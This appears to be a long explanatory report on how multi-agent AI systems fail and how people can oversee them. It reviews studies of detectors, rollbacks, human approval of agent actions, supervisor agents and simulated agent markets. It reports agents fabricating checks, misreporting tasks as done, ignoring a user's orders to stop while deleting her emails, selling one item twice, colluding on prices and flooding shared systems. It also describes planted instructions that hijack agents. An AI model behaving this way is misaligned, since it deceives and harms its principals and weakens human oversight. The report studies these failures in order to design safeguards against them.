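Xie and colleagues also tested the defence with parts removed. With no defence, 2.2% of results were clean. When the software could check claims but not block messages or send them back, 3.1% were clean, although the agents used almost 35,000 tokens. Detecting false claims achieved almost nothing unless the software could act on them. This is indirect evidence for enforcing rules outside the model, though the experiment did not compare a rule in a prompt with the same rule in software.

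The defence may work less well outside the experiment, where it verified uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. No such reference exists for whether a particular hall admits outside caterers, so the software would have to ask the hall or leave the claim marked as uncertain. The attacker in the experiment also sent only one message and did not adapt when the defence blocked it.

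### Why a good detector produces so many false alarms

AGrail's low share of usable results shows that a system can become safer by blocking most of its own work. As with the scanners for malicious skills, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when good handoffs far outnumber bad ones.

Suppose a marketplace processes 10,000 handoffs a day, and 1% of them are bad. Its detector catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones.

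| | Flagged | Allowed through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad handoffs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good handoffs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All handoffs | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

More than two-thirds of the alerts are false. If a share *p* of handoffs is bad, the detector catches a share *d* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, the share of alerts that are correct is

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

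which is 31% here. The detector looks worse as the agents improve. If only 0.1% of handoffs were bad, it would catch 9 of them and raise about 200 false alarms, so only 4% of its alerts would be correct.

False alarms also add up within a job. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of good handoffs and its mistakes are independent, a job that needs 20 good handoffs has a 33% chance of being interrupted at least once.

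How much this matters depends on what happens after an alert. The software could return most flagged handoffs to the sending agent for correction, which would use some tokens and add a short delay, and hold only those that would lead to a payment or the release of private data. If one handoff in twenty were of that kind and alerts were spread evenly across all handoffs, about 14 of the day's 288 alerts would need closer attention. Even 14 may be too many for a person to review if each takes an hour.

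A second detector can remove some false alarms, but it helps less if it uses the same evidence as the first. Wang and colleagues cite Zanolini's study of AI monitors that approve payments. At the same level of safety, the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% of correct payments, while a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9%.

### Errors that enter early and surface late

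Xie and colleagues planted the errors they studied, while Wang and colleagues examined errors that arose on their own in 95 failed runs from two public collections. Of these runs, 29 came from Magentic-One, the system with the two ledgers, and 59 from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts named for their roles. The other seven came from a mix of systems. Anthropic's Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error began, how it spread and whether it was detected.

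In the 88 Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs, errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through. The failure showed a median of 5.5 steps later, and the longest delay was 126 steps. About 42% of errors in the whole sample were bad decisions by agents that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never performed. Most errors first affected the plan or the agents' notes, where later steps could reuse them.

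The two main systems failed in different ways.

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 29 | 59 |
| Median steps from error to visible failure | 18 | 5 |
| Error began with something an agent made up | 7% | 39% |
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 90% | 64% |
| Somebody or something flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |

In 68 of the 95 runs, the agents received or produced evidence against the error before the failure. They acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

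Magentic-One flagged problems more often because its supervisor uses the progress ledger to look for loops. But when the supervisor replanned, it tended to change the next action and keep the false assumption that had caused the loop, so the same problem returned in a slightly different form. In the conference example, suppose the supervisor's notes wrongly list the hall as allowing outside caterers. Three caterers decline the job because they know the hall's rule. The supervisor detects that it is making no progress, but it contacts a fourth caterer instead of rechecking the note about the hall.

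In 55% of the Magentic-One failures, the model provider's content filter blocked the request that the supervisor uses to review its progress. The supervisor crashed, and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had produced, when it should have reported that the job had failed.

Across all 95 runs, no response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Detection may still work in other runs, because the collections contain failed runs and would leave out a team that noticed its mistake, corrected it and finished the job. Wang and colleagues also had no independent human check of Claude's records. In the 88 runs with human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the humans' "decisive mistake" 59% of the time, but the two labels mark slightly different things.

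Based on their records, a separate judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored might have helped in 74% of runs, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits might have helped in 67%. Restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. These are judgements about past runs, and nobody has rerun the agents with the extra checks.

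### Going back to an earlier state

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to it. If the supervisor saves its ledger before contacting hotels and later finds that a web page has corrupted it, it can restore the saved version. It should also record why it rolled back, or it may read the same page again and make the same mistake.

A rollback, like the fresh start in Magentic-One, changes the agents' memory but not the outside world, so a supervisor restored to a point before it paid the hotel may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a security analysis of five agent frameworks in which Wu and colleagues demonstrated such a double payment. The organiser can prevent this by keeping a list of completed outside actions that no rollback erases and requiring every restored agent to check it before acting.

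The supervisor needs compensating actions, which offset the outside effects of earlier ones. It can cancel a hall booking, return unused stock or ask an airline for a refund. If all three bookings have the wrong date, it must cancel each one under that supplier's terms. A hall that charges 20% for cancellation would keep $1,040 of the $5,200. Cancelling can also fail if the hotel's system is down or its deadline has passed.

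These actions are easier to arrange in advance than during an emergency. Wang and colleagues describe a system, Planarian, that records a compensating action for each change it makes on a remote service and runs those actions during a rollback. A supervisor could do something similar by saving the cancellation address, deadline and fee with each booking.

### Delays, caps and circuit breakers

A clearance period is a delay between an agreement and the moment it becomes binding, during which a principal can cancel. Reid and colleagues recommend it for deals between organisations, because one side can't reverse such a deal alone. In their example of a procurement agent that checked its spending limit only once, a clearance period would have given the buyer time to notice the unauthorised purchase. But a person or an automated system still has to check the deal during that time. The seller also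 has to hold the goods, and a hotel with another customer waiting may refuse the delay or charge for it.

Caps limit the damage before anyone discovers a problem. Besides a total spending limit, the organiser can set a rate cap, which limits how much an agent can do in a given period. If agents can spend at most $500 an hour and the organiser takes three hours to notice a fault, the loss can't exceed $1,500. Reid and colleagues also suggest limits on how many agents a supervisor can run at once and how often they can send requests to other software. A low cap can stop legitimate work, such as a single $5,200 payment for the hall, so the organiser may need a separate approval process for large purchases.

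A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. For example, the organiser's software might suspend all new bookings if suppliers reject five orders in ten minutes or if the total committed rises above $9,000. A breaker that measures the team's total would catch a problem that a cap on the venue agent could miss because several agents contribute to it while each stays within its own limit. Operators can also use circuit breakers to pause a whole market.

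The breaker needs a rule for restarting as well as for stopping. If it restarts automatically after a minute and the supervisor's notes still contain the false assumption, the same orders will resume. If it waits for a person, a false alarm at night could hold up the conference until morning. A gradual response may work better, in which the software slows new orders, then blocks payments, and stops all work only if the problem continues. Agents should still be able to cancel bookings during a pause, because blocking cancellations could increase the loss.

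### Actions that nobody can reverse

Some actions in the conference job are easy to undo, while others leave something behind whatever the organiser does.

| Action | What the organiser can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor changes its plan | Restore a checkpoint | The cost of the lost work |
| The venue agent places a free hold on a hall | Release the hold | Usually nothing |
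| The catering agent orders food | Cancel before the deadline | A cancellation fee |
| The venue agent pays a non-refundable deposit | Ask the hotel for an exception or start a dispute | The loss of the deposit |
| The supervisor emails guests the wrong date | Send a correction | Guests who act on the first email |
| The travel agent sends passport details to the wrong company | Ask the company to delete them | Copies that the organiser can't trace |

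The last three should get the strictest checks because they cannot be reliably undone. The 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied provide no evidence about recovering from such actions, since none of the failures had a lasting effect on an outside system.

Where possible, the supervisor can delay these actions until it has checked the whole plan. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, a system that queues an agent's outgoing actions and checks them together before releasing them. The conference supervisor could take free holds on the hall, the caterer and the flights, compare their dates and conditions, and pay only if they fit together. This would catch the clash between the hall's in-house caterer and the outside order before the organiser lost any money, if the form included the hall's conditions. Fares may rise while the supervisor waits, and some hotels won't hold a room without a deposit,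 so the organiser would sometimes have to pay before the supervisor had finished checking.

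## What human reviewers can and cannot supervise

Suppose the hotel won't hold the hall without a non-refundable deposit, and the catering agent hasn't yet found a caterer allowed in the hall. The organisation could lose the deposit if it pays now or the hall if it waits. Someone there can weigh those risks, perhaps after phoning the hotel, but only if the request arrives in time and they read it properly.

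### Which decisions should reach a person

Reid and colleagues suggest that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, high-impact, novel or low-confidence. In the conference job, paying the deposit is irreversible, and booking the $5,200 hall is high-impact even if the organiser can cancel it. A first order from an unknown caterer is novel. The venue agent's proposal is low-confidence if the agent couldn't confirm the hall's catering rules. They also suggest that people review actions that affect outsiders, but nearly every booking does, so this test alone would send almost everything to a person.

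A rough calculation can help set the cost threshold for review. If a share *p* of actions are wrong, each error costs *L* and a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, review saves an average of *pdL* per action. Suppose 2% of bookings are wrong, each wrong booking loses its full price and the reviewer catches half of them. Reviewing the hall booking then saves $52, while reviewing a $20 coffee order saves 20 cents. If four minutes of a reviewer's time costs $4, review pays for itself on bookings above $400. The calculation doesn't work for harms that are hard to price, such as sending a speaker's passport details to the wrong company.

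Novelty and confidence are harder to measure than cost. An agent that has made up a catering rule may report it with complete confidence. The organiser would do better to rely on signs that ordinary software can check, such as a first payment to a supplier, a field with no source, or conflicting results from two agents.

People may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to its individual steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some users probably reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. Still, the organiser could review the conference plan once before any agent spends money, then approve each irreversible step separately.

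### How carefully people read approval requests

Most permission requests are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To measure how often people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

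Adding the testers to the automatic check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 commands and the testers caught only six, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%. However, Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made the automatic check the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on real projects might be more careful.

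Developers describe a similar loss of attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These self-reports probably overstate how careful people are.

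Some requests give even a careful reviewer little information to judge them by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do. A request to run a setup script, for instance, can look routine even when the script contains arbitrary code.

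Setting rules in advance may not solve this, because people often use such rules to postpone the decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. People who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 20 percentage points less. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

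Some of those approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as going beyond the task. The study also involved no real money or messages. Still, the result suggests that the conference organiser should set what rules it can in advance, such as forbidding agents to send passport details to anyone but the airline.

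### When no single record shows the problem

A reviewer can read a request carefully and still approve something forbidden when the evidence is in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can't tell from the request that the file contains raw invoice rows.

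They tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
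| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It is unclear whether arranging that information helped further, because after adjustment the difference between the last two displays could plausibly be anything from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Real reviewers would also see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and might be less alert.

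A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of a web-browsing agent. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, the twelve participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated result and stop checking it independently.

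Adding more agents makes the record harder to follow. One developer Salerno and colleagues interviewed said he couldn't really perceive what his coding tool's sub-agents were doing or what instructions they had. The conference reviewer has another difficulty, because the venue supplier keeps its agent's log on its own servers. Reid and colleagues recommend that each handoff include a short, readable statement of who sent what to whom and why, along with a diagram of how information moved between agents. A marketplace operator would have to require suppliers to provide both.

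### More alarms than the staff can review

The detector described earlier raised 288 alarms a day. If a person reviews every alarm and each takes four minutes, the work takes 19.2 hours. A reviewer who can sustain six hours of careful review a day would need 2.2 colleagues. In general, for *A* alarms a day, *m* minutes per alarm and *h* hours of review per person, the number of reviewers needed is

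*N* = *Am*/(60*h*)

which is 3.2 here. In practice the marketplace would have to employ at least four, and more to cover holidays and illness.

Suppose there are only two reviewers for 288 alarms a day. At four minutes per alarm, they can review 180 a day, so the backlog grows by 108 a day and reaches 540 after five days. They could keep up by spending two and a half minutes on each alarm instead. Reviews can get shorter like this without anyone deciding that they should, especially since dismissing an alarm is usually right.

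To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long each decision takes and how often reviewers overrule the agents. If the workload exceeds the limit, the marketplace has to hire more people or change the system. The table compares three changes. The error rates in its last two rows are invented for illustration.

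| Change | Alarms a day | Reviewers needed | Bad handoffs that never reach a reviewer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 288 | 3.2 | 10 | A growing backlog |
| Slow the agents to 6,250 handoffs a day | 180 | 2.0 | 6 | 3,750 handoffs a day wait or go elsewhere |
| Raise the alarm threshold, so the detector catches 70% of bad handoffs and flags 1% of good ones | 169 | 1.9 | 30 | Three times as many errors get through |
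| Add an automatic check that clears half of the false alarms and a tenth of the true ones | 180 | 2.0 | 19 | Extra computing, and errors that both checks miss |

Slowing the agents is reasonable when a late booking does less harm than a wrong one. The marketplace can pause low-priority jobs first. A higher threshold is safer for actions that are easy to reverse. The extra check is worthwhile only if it uses evidence that was unavailable to the detector.

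### Testing reviewers and letting them intervene

These calculations count only the alarms that reach reviewers, who may still approve a bad handoff. The marketplace can measure how often they do by planting errors among the real requests. Reid and colleagues suggest using invented failures, known bad results and replays of past near misses. For past cases, someone first has to work out the right answer without time pressure, so that the marketplace can compare it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

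Measuring a reviewer's catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Planting three errors a day would provide 100 in about seven working weeks and increase the reviewers' workload by only 1%. Some errors should arrive late in a shift, since Anthropic's testers did worst after many requests. The software also has to block any planted payment that a reviewer approves, because otherwise the test could cause a real loss.

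Reid and colleagues propose a second test, in which reviewers are given a completed job and asked to reconstruct what happened and where someone could have intervened. This can reveal that the records are inadequate even when the reviewers are attentive. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people to make from the beginning, because reviewers who only approve agents' work may gradually lose the skill to judge it.

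Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. For the conference, they should be able to pause the supervisor, revoke its payment credential, cancel unsent orders and take over the job by hand. A message asking the agent to stop isn't enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting emails from her inbox and ignored her instructions to stop.

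Rejecting one action may also leave the agent free to do the same thing another way. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate options for rejecting an action and ruling out the whole approach. If a reviewer refuses a hotel deposit because the organiser wants to check the catering rules first, the supervisor agent shouldn't pay a different hotel instead.

Being able to interrupt an agent may matter more than approving every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run longer without approval but interrupt it more often. This works for someone watching a single agent, but a marketplace reviewer can't watch thousands of them.

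### An agent as the manager

If people can't keep up, another agent could review the work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an attempt at this in small shops in the company's offices. An agent called Claudius chose products, set prices and dealt with customers. In the first phase it lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added an agent called Seymour Cash to manage Claudius. Seymour Cash set targets, and financial decisions needed its approval.

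Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. The shops began to make money, but they also had newer models, better tools and revised instructions. Anthropic thinks the improvement may have come despite Seymour Cash.

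The two agents, a manager and a shopkeeper, ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to agree. An employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of running the business.

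Fixed procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which made its promises more realistic. A third agent, which handled only custom merchandise, also did well, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its role was clearly separate. Claudius still had no access to a payment system and had to go through a person to buy stock. This is Anthropic's account of one business in which many things changed at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

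Claude Code's automatic check did much better than Seymour Cash, probably in part because it had the narrower job of recognising dangerous commands, while Seymour Cash had to weigh a customer's complaint against a sales target. A supervisor agent that has to finish the conference and also approve its own team's spending has a job more like Seymour Cash's.

### Separating planning, acting and judging

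In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) argues that the problem is structural. In common frameworks for building teams of agents, a single agent can plan a task, carry it out and evaluate the result. Developers may assign these roles to different agents, but often only through the agents' instructions, so nothing stops a confused or manipulated agent from acting outside its role. Ruan cites tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

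Ruan proposes three branches, as in a government. One sets the task and its rules, another does the work within those rules, and a third checks the result before the system releases it or does anything irreversible. For the conference, the supervisor would write the plan but have no access to money. The venue agent would propose a booking. A judging agent would compare that booking with the organiser's original request and the hotel's contract, and only its approval would release the payment. The judging agent couldn't change the plan or choose a hall.

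Ordinary permissions could enforce this division. Ruan's full design is far more elaborate, with blockchain contracts, secure hardware and a court-like body for disputes. It comes from the NetX Foundation, which promotes its own blockchain and token. The case study describes a design without testing it, so it provides an argument for separation but no measurement of how many errors separation prevents.

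The main objection is that separate agents built on one model can share errors, as Claudius and Seymour Cash did. Suppose the venue agent makes a mistake on 5% of jobs and the judge independently misses 10% of those mistakes. Then 0.5% of jobs would have an uncaught mistake. But if half of the mistakes came from a blind spot both agents shared, the judge would miss all of that half and 10% of the rest, leaving uncaught mistakes in 2.75% of jobs. Separation would still stop the venue agent from paying without approval, but the approval would be much weaker evidence that the job was done correctly.

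A different model or outside evidence can reduce the overlap, as in a vote among agents. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its automatic check scored much better. For the conference, a judging agent could handle the menu changes and small orders, leaving a person to decide on the deposit, the passport details and the email to guests. The person would then have time to phone the hotel.

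## How agents behave when they trade with one another

A person can phone a hotel to decide whether to pay one deposit, but can't see whether every hotel in town has settled on the same price or whether a hundred other agents are about to book the same hall. Both problems depend on how agents respond to one another, and researchers have mostly studied them in simulated markets.

### Buying from the first seller to reply

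In Magentic Marketplace, the simulated trading platform from October 2025, Bansal and colleagues had customers' agents look for either a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor. One market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and a larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating.

To measure how well an agent shopped, Bansal and colleagues calculated the customer's gain from each purchase. If customer *i* pays the price *Pⱼ* in transaction *j*, the gain is

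*U*ᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢ*F*ᵢⱼ − *P*ⱼ

Here *F*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *V*ᵢ is what the customer thinks a suitable order is worth, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the average price of the items. For a meal that costs $12 on average, *V*ᵢ is $24. A customer who pays $10 for it gains $14, but loses the $10 if the restaurant lacks the required outdoor seating. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' gains and losses. It ignores the businesses' profits and assigns no value to an order that meets only some of the requirements.

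The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open-weight models. Newer models have since superseded all of them, so the results describe agents of 2025.

With keyword search, the proprietary models achieved more welfare than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items, ignoring any extras. When the platform gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

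Agents also favoured whichever business replied first, choosing the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, although the gap was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time.

The ratio compares how often agents chose the first and third proposals. It doesn't measure how often they missed a better offer by refusing to wait, and a customer loses nothing if the agent takes the first of three equally good offers. But welfare fell when search results were longer, which suggests that the habit can do harm. Bansal and colleagues think that agents that contact unsuitable businesses receive more poor proposals early and then accept one. If a venue agent behaved this way, it would choose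 a mediocre hotel that replied instantly over a better one that took an hour, and hotels would have more reason to invest in fast software than in good halls.

In another test, businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as awards they hadn't won, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Some also inserted instructions telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulation attempts, and GPT-4.1 resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two of the smaller models were much easier to manipulate, and the inserted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

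Agents may have become better at resisting false claims since then. In a test from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The test didn't involve shopping, so it doesn't show whether newer agents still take the first offer.

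### Promising one item to several buyers

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which every agent both buys and sells, and keeps its stock and history between trades. In Magentic Marketplace, each agent had only one of those roles, and nothing carried over from one purchase to the next. *BazaarBench* ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, with a single model running all the agents in each market. The goods came from a public sample of eBay listings.

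They then copied each market as it stood on day 30 and ran every copy for another seven days. In each copy, the model under test controlled the same 20 agents. With three markets, five models and three sets of instructions, this made 45 runs. Every copy of a market started with the same goods, histories and trading partners, so differences between them mostly reflect the model and its instructions. But each combination ran only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

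Wang and colleagues looked for six types of failure. The table adds up the attempts by all five models.

| Failure | Attempts under ordinary instructions | Attempts under adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating an item's condition | 9 | 1,056 |
| Listing an item the seller doesn't have | 34 | 233 |
| Promising one item to several buyers | 71 | 116 |
| Confirming a deal before inspection or delivery | 188 | 284 |
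| Exposing private data or moving the deal off the platform | 1,011 | 2,056 |
| Making false claims about reputation | 26 | 37 |

The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private. The adversarial instructions also told them to get money from other agents, for example by overstating an item's condition or listing goods they didn't own, so the large increases in the first two rows are unsurprising. The privacy row counts every photo agents sent without choosing the privacy option, which partly explains its high numbers.

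Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. GPT-5.4 did this 7 times and GPT-5.4-mini did it 28 times. In one case, a GPT-5.5 agent with a single tablet promised it to two people. Each conversation could look reasonable by itself, because the conflict appears only when someone compares the two.

A third set of instructions gave the agents sales and purchase targets with deadlines, without asking them to break any rules. Attempts to promise an item twice rose 51%, from 71 to 107, while the number of deals the tested agents made as sellers rose 18%, from 916 to 1,084, so more trading explains only part of the increase. A supplier that tells its venue agent to close three bookings by Friday might see a similar effect.

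Wang and colleagues also measured how many of the sellers' deals the platform recorded as completed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
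| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.5 seems to have mostly disregarded the instructions to cheat. Under them, it tried five times to overstate an item's condition or list goods it didn't have, compared with 12 times under ordinary instructions. GPT-5.4-mini's small increase is less reassuring, because under both sets of instructions it listed 22 items it didn't have.

### How the simulator's rules shaped these results

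BazaarBench doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, because people who trade through classified ads often make their own arrangements by message. The listing stays open, whereas an ordinary online shop's software would take a sold-out item off sale. The seller's agent therefore has to remember that it has already promised the item to someone.

This rule probably explains most of the 15.4% figure. Under ordinary instructions, the agents rarely overstated an item's condition or listed goods they had never owned, so most of the bad deals must have involved items they had already sold. Selling an item twice was the agents' mistake, but many shops' software would have stopped it. Reserving stock would do less to prevent the increase under adversarial instructions, which came largely from exaggerated descriptions and nonexistent goods. All 45 runs used the same platform checks,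 so there is no direct comparison with a market that reserves stock.

The inspection rule also made cheating easier. A buyer who met the seller could inspect the item before confirming the deal, but the inspection tool returned the quality score stored with the listing, not the item's true condition. In 16,396 inspections, the score contradicted the advertised condition only 39 times. The simulator also recorded 2,319 warnings that a listing didn't match the seller's stock, but it never showed them to buyers.

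Buyers' agents usually acted on bad news when they received it. In the adversarial runs, inspection gave a score below the advertised condition in 38 deals, and the buyers cancelled 31 of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that the buyers' main problem was a lack of accurate information.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the results as if every inspection revealed the truth and every buyer refused a bad item. Of the 370 bad deals under adversarial instructions, only 14 would have gone through, all of them for shipped goods that the buyer couldn't inspect. Cheating would also have become much less profitable. In the original results, adversarial instructions raised the agents' average weekly earnings from $20 to $33. With perfect inspection, earnings would have risen only from $17.65 to $18.18. However, nobody reran the market with these inspections, and dishonest sellers might have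 shipped more goods to avoid them.

### What a better model was worth

An agent can also cost its principal money by negotiating less well than the other side's agent. Project Deal, the classified-ad market in Anthropic's office, provides some evidence because Anthropic ran four copies at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller and less capable model.

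Participants exchanged goods only for deals made in one copy of the market, where all the agents were Opus and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Nobody carried out the deals Haiku made, though participants didn't know which copy was real until the end.

People represented by Opus made about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Opus also got better prices for the same item, earning about $2.68 more as a seller and paying about $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. But the items that sold weren't a random sample, and Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

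The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The conference organiser therefore can't rely on their own satisfaction with the venue agent's price as a sign that the price is good. The organiser would learn more by asking a second agent, or a person, for a competing quote.

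Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. The agents also lacked information that their principals could easily have given them. For example, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The interviews that prepared the agents lasted less than ten minutes, and nobody approved a deal before it was final. Anthropic says real agents should not work this way.

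### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Suppose it costs each of three caterers $10 to provide a lunch, and customers will pay up to $16. If all three charge $16, one of them can win every order by charging $15.99. The others then have a reason to go lower, and competition should eventually bring the price close to $10. But if each caterer expects the others to match any cut, all three may keep charging $16. When sellers keep prices high by watching one another's prices, without agreeing to do so, it is called tacit collusion.

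A simple model shows when this pays. Let *n* sellers share a total profit of Π in each round. A seller who undercuts the others takes nearly all of Π once, and almost nothing later because the others cut their prices in response. A seller who keeps the price high earns Π/*n* in every round. If *δ* is the chance that the market continues to another round, keeping the price high is worth more when

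Π/[*n*(1 − *δ*)] > Π

which means *δ* > 1 − 1/*n*. With three sellers, *δ* has to be above 67%, and with eight it has to be above 87.5%. Agents can check and change prices every few seconds, so the next round is almost certain to come, and the condition is easy to meet even with many sellers.

Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent warned the others that a price war would cost them their margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

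When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the cent through the public listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it doesn't report how far the prices were above cost. Equal prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because strong competition can also lead sellers to charge the same amount. Still, the experiment suggests that an operator can't prevent collusion just by banning private messages between sellers. Customers couldn't easily detect it either, since all the quotes they received would look normal next to one another.

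### Flooding a shared system and switching together

A hotel chain's booking system can answer only a limited number of requests at once. An agent that checks for a free hall every second will find one sooner than an agent that checks every hour, so each agent gains from sending more requests. But if every agent checks every second, the system may become too busy to book anything, which delays everyone.

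In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on common practices, but whether they keep to an agreement depends on their instructions and the underlying model.

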